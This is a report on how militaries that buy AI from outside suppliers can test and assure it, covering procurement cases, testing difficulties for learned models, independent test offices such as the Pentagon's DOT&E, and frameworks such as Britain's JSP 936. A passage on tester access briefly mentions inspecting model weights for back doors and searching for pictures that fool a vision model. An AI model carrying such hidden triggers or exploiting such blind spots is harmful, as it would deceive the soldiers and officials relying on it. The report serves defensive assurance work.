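# How militaries without frontier AI laboratories can test and assure the AI they use

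## Militaries that use AI they did not build

Most armed forces that use artificial intelligence buy it from outside suppliers. Frontier laboratories, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, are few, and nearly all are American or Chinese. The narrower software inside a drone or a radar also tends to come from a private firm, often a foreign one, which knows far more than the army about how the software was developed. The army still has to decide whether soldiers can rely on it. Assurance means establishing justified confidence that a system will behave as intended in its intended use, and a buyer without its own laboratory has to do this for a product it cannot fully inspect.

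Militaries have long tested what they buy, and much of what they know carries over to AI. But Goussac and Boulanin (2026), in *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, point out that acceptance tests were developed for aircraft, missiles and vehicles, which give the same result under the same conditions. Systems that learned their behaviour from data fit the assumption of repeatable results poorly. Procurement agencies can wait until a system demonstrably meets the old standards or look for new measures that suit it better. Waiting may leave soldiers without equipment that an opponent already has, and new measures are useful only if they catch the failures that matter.

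### What militaries buy

The Romanian Ministry of National Defence has signed a contract worth €30.7 million before tax for 34 small Vector surveillance drones, which the German company Quantum Systems is to deliver in 2027. The ministry's announcement covers aircraft and conversion kits and does not mention AI. But Military Periscope's *Romania Selects Quantum Systems Vector Reconnaissance Systems Through EU SAFE Program* (2026) links the order to the Vector AI model, and Quantum Systems' (2025) data sheet for that model lists onboard object detection, classification and tracking in ordinary and infrared video. A lot of military AI probably arrives this way. Goussac and Boulanin describe it as typically an enabling technology inside a platform or an upgrade, so an army can acquire software trained to recognise objects without anyone having written a requirement for it.

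Decision-support software helps a headquarters gather information, compare options and draft plans. The newer products are built on language models, which learn from very large amounts of text to produce text in reply to a request. France's defence ministry notified the Paris company Mistral of a framework contract on 16 December 2025, according to Army Recognition's *France deploys Mistral AI across military to accelerate operational decision making*. The contract gives the armed services, and public bodies such as the aerospace research office ONERA, access to models, assistants, document tools and custom agents. AMIAD, the ministry's agency for defence AI, oversees it. A framework contract gives the ministry more flexibility than a single-use contract would, according to TechRepublic's *Mistral AI Wins French Military Deal*. That flexibility makes testing harder because each unit may assemble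 something different from the same parts, so there is no single product to test.

An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools and memory. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Agentic AI Solution for ISCM* (2025), a contract notice, records a Royal Navy order for an agent, signed with Frontera Holding Company on 18 November 2025. The order was placed without competition and is worth £111,734 before tax, which is tiny by defence standards. It covers a fifteen-month trial with 25 to 50 people, who should be able to judge by the end whether the navy ought to adopt the agent, so the purchase is itself a kind of test. Larger orders seem likely to follow elsewhere. FCC Singapore, the French chamber of commerce there, quotes Ng Chad-Son, head of Singapore's Defence Science and Technology Agency, calling agents "a key focus".

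### Who the buyers are

Britain, France and India have large defence research establishments with their own scientists, laboratories and test ranges. India's defence ministry also agreed in October 2026 to a five-year AI programme with the Indian start-up Sarvam, covering decision support among other uses, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Sarvam Inks 5-Year Pact With Defence Ministry For AI Projects* (2026).

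A large defence establishment may still lack the expertise to judge an AI model. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026), a brief from a Washington think tank, cites a 2025 parliamentary inquiry which found that AI expertise had limited influence on British acquisition decisions. Britain's AI Model Arena tests models in realistic mission conditions, but it is still a pilot. The experts available will also have less time to assess models under a fast-track process that opened in April 2026. It is meant to take software and AI through procurement in three months, whereas contracts above £20 million used to take six and a half years on average.

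The Netherlands, Norway, Singapore and Estonia are small but technically advanced. Singapore is the extreme case. According to its partner Mistral AI, Singapore's DSO National Laboratories employs more than 1,800 engineers and scientists and set out to train language models from scratch and run them entirely on its own premises. Other small states buy ambitious systems but have far fewer people to support them. Estonia, Latvia and Belgium received their first Blaze interceptor drones in early 2026. The Latvian defence minister called the system fully autonomous in The Baltic Times' *Latvia, Estonia and Belgium receive first Blaze interceptor drones* (2026). States of this size have skilled people but seldom many to spare, so one team may have to cover everything from interceptors to planning software.

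Many other militaries have almost no test staff and rely on whatever evidence the supplier chooses to show them. Goussac and Boulanin conclude that states' legal obligations and policy commitments on military AI require them to keep an independent capacity to test suppliers' claims. A ministry that has no machine-learning engineers would find this hard to do.

These categories of buyer overlap, since a state can build one system and have no part in building the next. The line between having a frontier laboratory and not having one is also unclear. Britain hosts Google DeepMind, one of the strongest AI laboratories in the world, but an American company owns it, and its presence in London does not by itself allow the British army to inspect a model. France has Mistral, which trains large general-purpose models and may well give the French government more access than a foreign supplier would.

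A hypothetical mid-sized army wants to buy a small reconnaissance drone from a foreign company. The drone's software draws a box on the video around anything it classes as an armoured vehicle, and an operator on the ground decides whether to report it. The company claims in its brochure that the software finds 95 per cent of armoured vehicles. The army expects to fly the drone over forest, often in snow, against an opponent who hides vehicles under nets and sets out decoys. It does not know that the company trained the software mostly on footage of dry, open country in summer. Its dozen test engineers understand aircraft and radios well, but none has ever trained a large model. So far the company has offered a demonstration unit but no information about what is inside it.

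### Why learned software is hard to test

Programmers write out the steps that most software follows. A machine learning model instead develops its own procedure as developers show it many examples and correct its wrong answers. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) treats older, hand-written AI as "just software" and applies its warnings only to machine learning.

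No tester can list every possible input to a learned model that processes images. A grey picture of only 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades for each pixel, can take 256^10,000 forms, a number with more than 24,000 digits, and a drone's camera produces far larger pictures many times a second. Nobody can list every input to an ordinary program or aircraft either, but behaviour between two tested points is usually close to the behaviour at those points. An aircraft that flies well at 1,000 metres and at 2,000 will almost certainly fly well at 1,500. Physics can also predict the exceptions, such as the rapid changes near the speed of sound. For most learned models, according to the guidebook, no theory predicts where such changes occur. Standard methods of trial design, which test a spread of conditions and fill in the gaps by calculation, therefore tend to make a learned system look more predictable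 than it is.

Small changes in the input can also change the output sharply. Engineers call this brittleness, and it means that failures can occur anywhere in the system's range, not just at the edges, where a tester would look for them. It also makes results hard to repeat. If the invented army flies the same route past the same tank twice, slight differences in light and angle will give the model different pixels, and the box may appear only once. The US Department of Defense advises measuring average and worst-case performance separately. Ordinary statistical trials can measure the average. Testing the worst case calls for a red team, people who play the opponent to find out how a system fails and use each result to choose the next attempt.

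Opacity is another problem. A vision model may contain hundreds of millions of learned numbers, and a person can't interpret any of them individually. The model can therefore pass a test for a bad reason. The drone's software might respond to the churned mud around a tank, which would work on the training ground and fail on a frozen road. Goussac and Boulanin remark that engineers struggle to locate the source of a failure, even after they have seen it, without some account of how the model produced its output.

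A model's performance shifts each time its developer retrains it on new data, and in general nobody can predict by how much or in which direction. Buyers often have good reasons to want easy updates. The Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs* (2026) announced a £3.1 million contract with the British company Arondite that will let the armed forces swap models from many suppliers in and out without replacing the systems underneath. That should reduce dependence on any one supplier, but a test result applies only to the model tested, so the armed forces will have to decide what to retest after every swap. Test results can also go out of date when the model stays the same. CSIS warns that a system which tested well can fail six months into operational use as adversaries adapt or the data changes.

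Formal methods can prove mathematical limits on how wrong a model can be, and the US Department of Defense recommends them as a complement to physical testing. But the early work the department describes applied only to one simple type of network, and attempts to extend it ran into problems of scale. For now, the evidence comes mainly from simulation and field trials, and Goussac and Boulanin rightly call the resulting picture partial.

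### What the supplier lets the tester see

What a tester can learn about an AI system depends a good deal on their access to it. Writers on the subject sort access into levels but disagree on the labels. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) counts training data as part of "white-box" access, whereas *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) puts it in a separate class, "outside-the-box". Describing access by what the tester holds is clearer.

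With black-box access, a tester can only send the system inputs and see its outputs, but this is enough to check many claims. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) gives the example of an image classifier that is supposed to stay accurate when pictures are noisy. The tester adds the specified noise to a set of test pictures and measures the accuracy. The invented army could do the same with haze or falling snow. It could also use unlabelled footage, because a mirror image of a scene should produce the same number of boxes as the original. However, *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) argues that sampling alone cannot efficiently cover the vast space of possible inputs, and that the results depend on how skilfully the evaluator chooses what to try.

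A tester who also holds the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, can run it on the military's own machines as often as necessary, without the supplier watching. The tester can also keep a copy of the exact version that passed, and examine how the model reaches its output. One standard technique calculates how strongly the output would change if each pixel changed, which produces a map of what the model is responding to. For the drone, the map might show whether the model is responding to the turret or the mud. Similar calculations can guide a search for pictures that fool the model, which is usually much quicker than guessing. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* adds inspection for back doors (hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers) and comparison of the weights of two versions. Comparing weights shows whether the supplier has changed the model,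 but not how the change will affect its behaviour in the field.

A tester who has both the weights and the training data can find out what the training data leaves out. The invented army's engineers could count the winter scenes, whereas with a black box they would have to fly in winter to discover that those scenes were missing. They could also look for wrong labels, check that none of their own test pictures had been in the training set, and trace a mistake back to the examples that may have caused it. With enough computing power, they could retrain the model without some of the data and see what changed.

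An organisation that deploys another company's model typically has what *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* calls grey-box access, meaning it holds the logs, the instructions given to the model and the record of an agent's actions, but not the weights or training data. For the strongest general-purpose models, outside evaluators often get only black-box access, at the developer's discretion. *Frontier AI Auditing* adds that companies often decline to guarantee that they will not train on the evaluation data. If a military sends its test questions to such a company's servers, the next version of the model may have learned the answers. Some developers do publish their weights, and the Cabinet Office has given the British firm Doubleword £2 million to provide access to leading models of this kind on infrastructure in Britain. But developers may publish weights without the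 data used to train them.

### The vocabulary of testing

A system's operating envelope is the stated range of conditions in which it is meant to work. For the drone, it might specify daylight, a maximum height, and no more than light snowfall. Britain's defence ministry requires suppliers and project teams to define something very similar, which it calls an "operational design domain". For learned software, the envelope is best treated as a claim that still needs checking across the whole range, because brittle software can fail well within the stated limits.

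An assurance case sets out a claim about a system, the evidence for it, and the argument that connects the two. People tend to skip the argument. Suppose the claim is that an army's drone finds nine in ten uncovered armoured vehicles in winter woodland, and the evidence is two hundred passes over a training area. The argument has to explain why those passes resemble the flights the army will make in a war. If the vehicles were all of one type and stood in the open, the evidence may be accurate and still not support the claim.

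Militaries collect such evidence in two kinds of test. In developmental testing, engineers check whether a system meets its technical specification while they are still building it. In operational testing, ordinary military users try the system in conditions as close as possible to combat, to see whether they can accomplish the mission with it. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a chapter on the US Air Force, describes the traditional sequence, in which developmental testing came first, an aircraft that failed operational testing went back to developmental testing, and one that passed went into service. The Academies' committee thinks this sequence does not work for AI, because models need continual retraining and so are never finished in the way an aircraft is.

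The tests still serve different purposes even if they no longer happen in sequence. The drone's software could find 95 per cent of the vehicles in a library of video clips, as the brochure promises, but operators could still switch off its on-screen boxes within a week because most of them mark tractors.

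## Setting up a tester independent of buyer and seller

The company selling the drone could test it, as could the army office buying it or a body that answers to neither. The company has an obvious interest in a good result. The buying office's staff want a drone that works, but by the time of the trial they have usually picked the supplier, promised a delivery date and defended the budget, and a bad result would make those decisions look bad. They also tend to write the summary that reaches the minister.

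An independent tester evaluates and reports on a system without answering to the supplier or the buying office. Its independence depends on who appoints its head, who pays for its work, who may read its reports, and how a bad report affects the purchase. Weakness in any of these can make the others ineffective. A director whom the head of procurement can dismiss will probably learn to soften criticism. Even a blunt report is of little use if only the buying office sees it.

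### The American testing office

In September 1983 Congress created a Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) inside the Pentagon. Responsible Statecraft's *Why would the Pentagon want to hide weapons testing results?* traces the office to the M16 rifle, which the services rushed to troops in Vietnam without fixing known jamming problems. The Army's tests of its own equipment remained a problem afterwards. *Bradley Vehicle* (1986), a report by Congress's audit office, GAO, on trials of an armoured troop carrier, concluded that the Army had set test conditions that influenced the outcome.

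Under the U.S. Code's *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*, the President appoints the director from civilian life, with the Senate's consent and without regard to party. The President can dismiss the director but must give both houses of Congress the reasons. The director is independent of every official responsible for buying weapons and can report views directly to the Secretary of Defense without anyone's approval. The director can see any department records or data the work requires. Since 2018 the law has specifically included data on any simulation that the services want to use to support a test.

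The services' own test organisations conduct most of the trials, but the director controls them at several points. Under the U.S. Code's *Operational test and evaluation of defense acquisition programs*, operational testing of a major weapon cannot start until the director has approved the plan, including its funding, in writing. The director also decides how many copies of the weapon to buy for the trial. The supplier's employees may not take part, except in jobs they would also do in combat. A study based only on computer models or documents does not count as operational testing. After the trial, the director sends the Secretary and Congress identical reports on whether the testing was adequate and whether the weapon is effective and suitable for combat.

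The office has its own line in the President's budget, but each weapons programme pays for its own trials. A manager short of money therefore has a reason to want a small trial, so the director's power over the trial plan matters more than it first appears.

The Pentagon cannot decide on full production until the director has reported, but an unfavourable report does not stop the purchase. The office has no legal power to shut anything down, as the CNN reporter Natasha Bertrand points out in *Hegseth gutted Pentagon office that said it would oversee testing*. The Secretary can read that a weapon does not work and still buy it, although Congress will know that the Secretary had been told.

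### The Sergeant York

One of the office's earliest cases was the Sergeant York, a pair of radar-directed 40-millimetre guns on a tank chassis, meant to protect troops from helicopters and ground-attack aircraft. The Army planned to buy 614 of them for about $4 billion. According to GAO's *Sergeant York* (1986), the Army tried to save time by using proven components, leaving the contractors largely alone and testing less than usual before production. Its contract with Ford Aerospace included options to buy more guns at fixed prices, which it had to exercise by set dates whether or not the gun had passed its tests. The options kept costs down, but they also gave officials a reason to continue production, because waiting meant losing the fixed price.

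The early tests went badly, but the data sheet for Congress gave little sign of it. The Army abandoned its original plan for testing reliability because the prototype it received was unacceptable. The contractor and the Army's project manager then ran some of the reliability tests together, which GAO's *The Army Should Confirm Sergeant York Defense Gun's Reliability and Maintainability* (1983) called a departure from normal procedure. GAO's Henry Connor (1984) told senators that the Army had planned to fire 15,000 rounds and drive 4,000 miles in one test of durability and reliability. It fired about 3,600 rounds and drove less than 300 miles, because time was short and subsystems kept failing. The data sheet noted only that there had been fewer test events than planned, without showing how large the shortfall was.

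Connor also found that several Army groups tested weapons and reported separately, and nobody was responsible for judging what the results meant together. Even if each group reports its own part accurately, a weapon with many separate weaknesses can look like one with a few small ones.

Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger ordered a series of tests in battlefield conditions in 1984, at a cost of $54 million according to Time. In a separate developmental test, which ended in May 1985, engineers found that the gun met 141 of the 163 contract specifications they tested. Army evaluators considered seven of the 22 failures particularly significant, including some in target detection. The operational test that ended in June was the first attempt to judge the gun in realistic battlefield conditions.

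The Army concluded from the operational test that the gun was significantly better than the weapon it was meant to replace. The testing office's director, Jack Krings, concluded that it was only marginally better than other air defence weapons already available, ineffective in its mission, and unsuitable for combat because it was so often out of action. Weinberger accepted Krings's evaluation and cancelled the programme on 27 August 1985, after the Army had received 64 guns. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Drops Gun After Seven Years and $1.8 Billion* (1985) reported that the Army had planned to spend another $3 billion. The battlefield tests cost about 3 per cent of what the Army had already spent on the gun.

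Part of the disagreement was about what to compare the gun with. An army testing the reconnaissance drone would face the same choice. Software that marks vehicles may look excellent compared with a tired operator watching raw video, but poor compared with a cheaper drone with two operators. The people who want the purchase to go ahead should not choose the comparison alone.

Ford Aerospace replied that the gun had met the Army's contractual specifications. That claim was overstated, given the 22 failures, but the company was right to point to the contract. GAO noted that the company's warranty covered the specifications under controlled test conditions and did not guarantee performance on a battlefield.

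The case is good evidence for having an independent tester, though slightly weaker than it looks. Weinberger also had political reasons to cancel a weapons program, since his critics in Congress said he had never disliked one. And the operational test took place in the fourth year of production, when cancellation could save the remaining money but not the $1.8 billion already spent.

### The cuts of 2025

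On 27 May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the testing office to drop every function the law did not require. The Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) limited it to 30 civilians and 15 military personnel, put its senior civilian leaders on leave and ended its contractor support within seven days. Before the order, the office had 126 authorised civilian posts, 106 of them filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). The number of authorised posts had risen to 45 by January 2026.

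GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the cuts had reduced the office's capacity to oversee tests. Staff were responsible for more programmes than before, some of them in fields they did not know. The office's oversight list also shrank from 265 programmes in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025, though the cuts don't explain all of that fall. According to Military Times (2026), some programmes had finished testing, the Pentagon had cancelled or merged others, and the office had decided that some no longer needed oversight.

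The gap is widest among weapons that the Pentagon buys quickly. In February 2026 the oversight list included only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on the "middle tier of acquisition", a fast track for prototypes and rapid fielding. Staff told GAO that the services could use this route to avoid legally required tests. The gap probably predates the cuts, because the fast track is outside the office's formal mandate and Congress had given the office $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 specifically to cover more of these programmes. This should worry buyers of military AI, because the pressure for speed that created the fast track also applies strongly to software.

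Some of the damage came from details that a planner might easily overlook. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit contractor, managed the office's test data, so stopping its contract disrupted access to the data for about two months. The office also lost its senior deputy directors, whose rank was roughly equal to a two-star general's when they argued with the services. It closed its directorate for emerging technologies, though it opened new units for cyber and space.

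Much of this evidence comes from staff describing their own workload, and they are unlikely to be neutral when their colleagues have just lost their jobs. GAO identified a higher risk of undocumented faults, but Military Times notes that nobody has confirmed a case of a faulty weapon reaching troops this way. That is only mildly reassuring, because a case would be harder to find with fewer people looking for faults.

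### What happened to the public reports

On 30 July, the Pentagon's testing office removed the links to 25 years of annual reports from its website, according to the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group. The office moved the reports to a restricted network that requires a military access card. The old files were still at their original web addresses on 17 August, and POGO has republished copies. Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026), published on 31 August, gives the impression that public reporting had ended, which goes further than what the Pentagon did.

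The office must still report to Congress every year and include an unclassified version. The most recent report, DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), is dated March, although the legal deadline is 31 January. The Pentagon has ended easy public access to the old reports, and an official who spoke to Responsible Statecraft did not clarify whether the public would see future ones. POGO argues that even this appears to break a law requiring the department to post its reports to Congress online.

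The Pentagon's explanation was that adversaries could use AI to combine scattered unclassified facts into detailed profiles of American weaknesses. The worry is reasonable. A list of the conditions in which a drone's software misses tanks would be very useful to an enemy with tanks. But hiding the links to documents that have been public for years does little to stop a foreign intelligence service, which presumably has copies. It does more to hinder journalists, voters, and smaller armies that were thinking of buying the same equipment.

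### The case for the cuts and the case against

In his order, Hegseth called some of the office's work redundant, said that it slowed the delivery of weapons, and put the savings from the cuts at more than $300 million a year. The services do have their own test organisations, and some people who value the office agree that it had grown too large. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'* (2025), Frank Kendall, a former Air Force Secretary, said that the office added value but was burdensome, and that scaling it back might make sense. There is also a serious argument for the cuts based on risk, because if soldiers have to wait three years for a thoroughly tested drone, they go without it for that time. Hegseth said in November 2025 that the Pentagon meant "to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk".

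William LaPlante, who ran weapons buying under President Biden, opposed the cuts in the same magazine. He argued that the people who manage or build a weapon may not tell you whether they tested it properly. The office often reported on programmes he was responsible for, which gives his view some weight. Greg Zacharias, the office's former chief scientist, predicted that the remaining staff would "unquestionably fail". Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross complained in an August 2026 letter to Hegseth that the department had supplied no analysis to justify the reorganisation (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026). Officials speaking anonymously to Bertrand linked the order to the office's plan to oversee Golden Dome, President Trump's missile defence project. The Pentagon denied any connection.

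The savings are small, at about 0.02 per cent of the Pentagon's proposed $1.5 trillion budget for 2027. The claim of duplication is partly true, but the Sergeant York case suggests that some duplication is useful, since the Army and the director interpreted the same trial differently. Delay is the hardest point to judge. Responsible Statecraft cites independent assessments which found that testing did not delay weapons unduly, but that may not hold for software that changes every few weeks. A smaller office might have been defensible, but it is much harder to defend making the cuts before establishing how many people the office needed, which it was still analysing a year later.

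Congress responded in December 2025 by requiring the Secretary to request enough money for the office to do its job. The administration has since proposed cutting the office's budget by two-thirds for fiscal 2027, according to Responsible Statecraft. The American law protected the director fairly well from the officials who buy weapons, but much less from the Secretary.

### Australia and Germany

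Testers in Australia and Germany are less independent of the buyer. Australia's army, navy and air force each have their own test units, which know the equipment well but belong to the service that is waiting for it. In 1997 Australia ordered eleven Super Seasprite helicopters for its navy. The Australian National Audit Office reported in 2009 that the navy had begun to accept them provisionally in 2003, before they met the full contracted standard. The navy stopped flying them in 2006 over concerns that included the flight control software, and the government cancelled the project in 2008 after spending more than A$1 billion. Provisional acceptance is attractive because it lets crews start training early, but it weakens the tester's position, because a tester who finds faults must then argue for withdrawing equipment the navy already has.

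Germany's technical test centres belong to BAAINBw, the agency that buys the equipment, so the tester and the buyer share a boss. The German army's G36 rifle lost accuracy when hot. In 2014 the Federal Court of Audit criticised the defence ministry for buying more of the rifles before it had settled the problem. In 2015 a group that included an outside research institute confirmed the loss of accuracy. A court in Koblenz ruled in 2016 that the ministry had no claim against the manufacturer because the rifles met the contract, which was much the same argument Ford Aerospace had made thirty years earlier.

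Both countries have capable test engineers, and both had independent national auditors. But auditors usually arrive after the money has been spent, and they rarely have a firing range. Neither country's experience proves that a separate testing office would have prevented the loss, but an office with the right to report before acceptance would at least have made it harder to reach the decision without deliberation.

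### A minimum design for the invented army

The hypothetical army cannot copy an American office, even on a smaller scale. It could afford a unit of about twelve people, outside the procurement agency, to test every kind of AI the army buys. The numbers below are rough estimates for this example and do not come from an existing unit.

| Role | Posts | Where the army finds them |
|---|---|---|
| Head of the unit | 1 | Open competition |
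| Machine-learning engineers | 3 | New recruits |
| Statisticians who design trials | 2 | New recruits or a university |
| Aircraft and sensor test engineers | 2 | The existing dozen |
| Security engineer to lead the red team | 1 | New recruit |
| Data manager | 1 | New recruit or retrained staff |
| Serving drone operator and armoured-vehicle crew member | 2 | Two-year postings |

Twelve staff would cost about €1.6 million a year, at an estimated €130,000 per post including pensions and office costs. Computing and secure storage might add €0.5 million, and 600 days of outside specialists at €1,250 a day another €0.75 million. The total is roughly €2.8 million, though it could plausibly be anywhere between €2 million and €4 million. That is about 9 per cent of the price of Romania's order for 34 Vector drones, which would be extravagant for testing a single purchase. It looks more sensible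 if the unit can complete three full evaluations a year, which is probably near the limit for twelve people.

The machine-learning engineers will be the hardest to recruit, because private companies pay them far more. If the army finds only one, that person should help choose the tests and check outsiders' work. The unit can hire contractors to build simulations, attack the vision model or examine its weights, and it could use a commercial testing firm or a shared test centre for some trials. It should adopt the American rule against taking advice from anyone who helped develop the system under test. It should also keep its own copy of all the data, so that it can still analyse them after a contract ends. The unit itself needs to decide what to test and sign the report.

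The minister would nominate the head for a single five-year term, and parliament's defence committee would confirm the choice. The minister would have to give the committee written reasons for dismissing the head early. The head would report directly to the minister, at the same rank as the head of procurement. The unit's core costs would have their own line in the defence budget. The drone programme would pay for the drone trial, which might cost another €300,000 to €600,000 for two weeks in winter. But the unit would set the amount before the programme could spend the money on anything else.

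Every purchase that contains learned software would go on the unit's list, however the army bought it. The unit's head could decline to test something but would have to record why. The list would not give the unit the capacity to test everything, but the army would know what had not been tested.

The unit probably should not have a veto. In a war, the army might reasonably want a drone that finds six in ten vehicles if the alternative is a soldier with binoculars, and a minister is better placed than a test engineer to answer for that choice. A veto would also give everyone a reason to pressure the tester. It would be enough to forbid the main order until the minister and the committee had received the same full report, and to require the minister to explain in writing any decision to go against it. The public version could include the finding that the software often misses hidden vehicles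 in snow but omit the type of net that defeats it.

For the drone, the report should give the number of flights planned and the number flown, both in total and over snow. If the weather allowed only four of the forty planned winter flights, the minister should read that on the first page.

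## Choosing a framework and building the assurance case

The invented army's test unit can run trials and report to the minister, but someone still has to decide what the trials should show. Several defence ministries have published frameworks for this since 2024, and they differ widely. Some assign duties to particular officials, while others give engineers a shared vocabulary and let them decide the rest. The British and American frameworks contain no pass marks, so an army that copies them must set its own, such as how many tanks a drone may miss.

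### The British directive

Britain's Ministry of Defence (MOD) has published perhaps the most detailed set of duties in *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), which officials usually call JSP 936. It applies to all defence projects that include AI. Its examples include object detection software for reconnaissance, so it would cover the invented drone. It excludes search engines, predictive text and common office tools where the risk is low.

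The project team does most of the work. It must define the conditions in which the AI should work, set performance targets for them, and show that the AI meets those targets, with enough confidence for the risk of failure. It must test across the full range of those conditions, including the extremes, and show that the system behaves safely outside them. It must check the finished model on data that was not used to build it. After an update, the team must test old behaviour as well as new, because a retrained model can lose abilities.

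Each use of AI also gets a risk rating, which determines who approves it. Critical risks go to the second permanent under secretary, one of the ministry's most senior civil servants, or in exceptional cases to a minister. Major risks go to a department-wide committee, and moderate and minor ones stay with the service or agency concerned. The rating reflects the risk that would remain if every control worked as intended, which seems a weak point. The drone's team could list the operator's check of every box as a control, get a lower rating and avoid senior scrutiny before anyone had tested whether tired operators check every box.

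Every service and agency must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, and its board must send the second permanent under secretary a yearly statement backed by auditable evidence. These officers are responsible for processes. MOD's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), a report on their first year, explains that they do not test or certify systems. A ministry that copied the post would therefore still need an independent tester.

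The directive requires as much confidence in AI from an outside supplier as in AI that the ministry builds, and it warns that teams may have to do extra assurance work where the supplier's evidence falls short. If the AI comes from abroad, the senior officer must be satisfied that it meets British policy. When the ministry buys a civilian robot or drone, the team has to work out how military conditions differ from those the designers had in mind, then test how much performance drops. The invented army could do the same with its foreign drone, which the company probably didn't design for snowy forest.

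MOD deliberately provides no scale of dependability. The people who own the risk judge whether the evidence is adequate. As one benchmark, the directive suggests showing that AI performs at least as well overall as the method it replaces. That would be useful for the drone, because the army can measure how many vehicles operators find on raw video. Leaving the numbers open is defensible when one document has to cover both payroll software and drones, and it is common outside defence too. *Beyond accuracy* (2026) examined 37 British and EU documents relevant to AI in public services and found that they call for testing but leave important choices about measures and thresholds to providers and public bodies. Without set thresholds, however, two careful teams could reach opposite verdicts on the same drone.

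Anyone can read the directive, but its toolkit for rating ethical risk is in a second part that is not available to the public, according to *Supporting Resources*, a page that accompanies a set of AI ethics cards. The ministry's Defence AI Centre has also published a handbook for practitioners, which the law firm Burges Salmon considers an important indication of how the ministry expects suppliers to provide evidence. A foreign army can therefore copy the British duties fairly easily, but would have to develop its own way of rating risk.

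### India, Japan, Europe and NATO

India's armed forces launched their Evaluating Trustworthy AI framework in October 2024, a month before the current version of the British directive. It gives developers and evaluators criteria under five headings: reliability and robustness, safety and security, transparency, fairness, and privacy. Accompanying guidelines suggest ways to meet the criteria. The framework focuses on the qualities of the product, whereas the British directive devotes more space to who is responsible for it. An army with test engineers and few committees may find the Indian approach easier to start with, but it would still need to decide who must reject a system that fails one of the criteria.

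Japan's defence ministry issued guidelines in June 2025 for research and development of equipment that uses AI. Officials classify a project as high or low risk, depending largely on how far the AI influences the use of destructive force, and high-risk projects go through legal and technical reviews. Sorting projects first saves effort, but it helps less when an army buys a finished foreign product, because the reviews take place during development, which the buyer does not run. An unarmed reconnaissance drone might also be classified as low risk, even though an artillery crew may fire at targets it reports.

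The European Defence Agency's May 2025 white paper on trustworthy AI is advisory and does not require any official to sign anything. Experts from governments, industry and research wrote it to help member states agree on terms, standards and methods. A small European army could use it to find the relevant standards but would need another source for its procedures.

A shared NATO certificate probably won't save members most of this work. The alliance's Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board began work on a certification standard for responsible AI in February 2023 and hoped to finish it that year, but in November 2024 MOD still described it as under development. An army that needs a drone soon shouldn't plan around it. Even a finished standard would probably show more about how a company develops its software than about whether the software finds vehicles under snow.

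### The United States and Australia

American guidance is more technical and more scattered. The Pentagon's 2025 guidebook on developmental testing gives test teams good advice about learned software, but the advice is not binding. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) found that AI-specific testing material sits in supplementary guidance like this, and that the core rules for testing software do not fully include it. A programme manager in a hurry could follow the rules and miss much of the advice. The testing office's legal powers over trial plans for major weapons apply regardless of the guidance.

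The council that coordinates the Pentagon's work on responsible AI did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), an account of a GAO audit. During that gap, Air Force officials trying to build their own oversight system had difficulty getting practices from other parts of the department. The council has resumed its meetings but still has no charter, and by February 2026 the office running the programme had filled three of its ten authorised posts. A ministry with a fraction of the Pentagon's staff would probably do better to give the job of coordination to a named person, since even the Pentagon struggles to keep such a council going.

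*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) reports that Australia's defence policy requires one identifiable person, the Accountable Officer, to answer for whatever each AI function does or decides, and that nobody can transfer this accountability to a technology. Other militaries could copy this rule at almost no cost. It would also prevent a common problem in failed purchases, where none of the officials involved was responsible for the part that failed.

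### How the British directive has worked

By October 2025, seventeen British defence organisations had appointed a senior officer for AI, including the Army and the Oil and Pipeline Agency. MOD described the work as being at "a formative stage". Over half of the organisations had introduced guidance and training on AI ethics, and a minority were not yet using AI. The most significant challenge across all the officers' statements was a shortage of suitably qualified and experienced staff. The officers also wanted more consistent contract terms. CSIS makes the related criticism that contracts do not yet contain concrete terms for the directive's duties to monitor a system and assure it again after changes.

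The report is a ministry's rather upbeat account of its own work, so its admissions are more convincing than its claim that the directive has made the ministry a leader in the field. It does not give the number of systems that officials rejected, restricted or withdrew, so readers cannot easily judge whether the directive has stopped a bad purchase. The shortage of staff should worry smaller militaries most, because even Britain, which has a large defence laboratory, cannot find enough people to do what its directive requires.

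In June 2026 Callum Cockburn and Sam Farrow published *AI Assurance in UK Defence*, a structured review of the directive's requirements that identifies eight areas of difficulty. These include the adequacy of evidence and argument, evidence management, human-AI interaction and ethics, according to PulseAugur's *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive*. The paper concludes that the directive is a foundation for governance but needs better methods, more guidance and more capable organisations. Cockburn and Farrow worked from the text of the requirements, so their paper is better evidence of gaps in the rules than of how project teams have coped.

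The directive recommends that teams measure how much of the operating envelope their tests covered, but it doesn't help them decide how much coverage is enough. In 2024, MOD acknowledged that the work was unfinished. It called the directive an "aiming point or ideal end state" and told teams that could not yet comply to understand the risk and plan a route to compliance. It also promised a review at least every two years, which made the first one due by November 2026.

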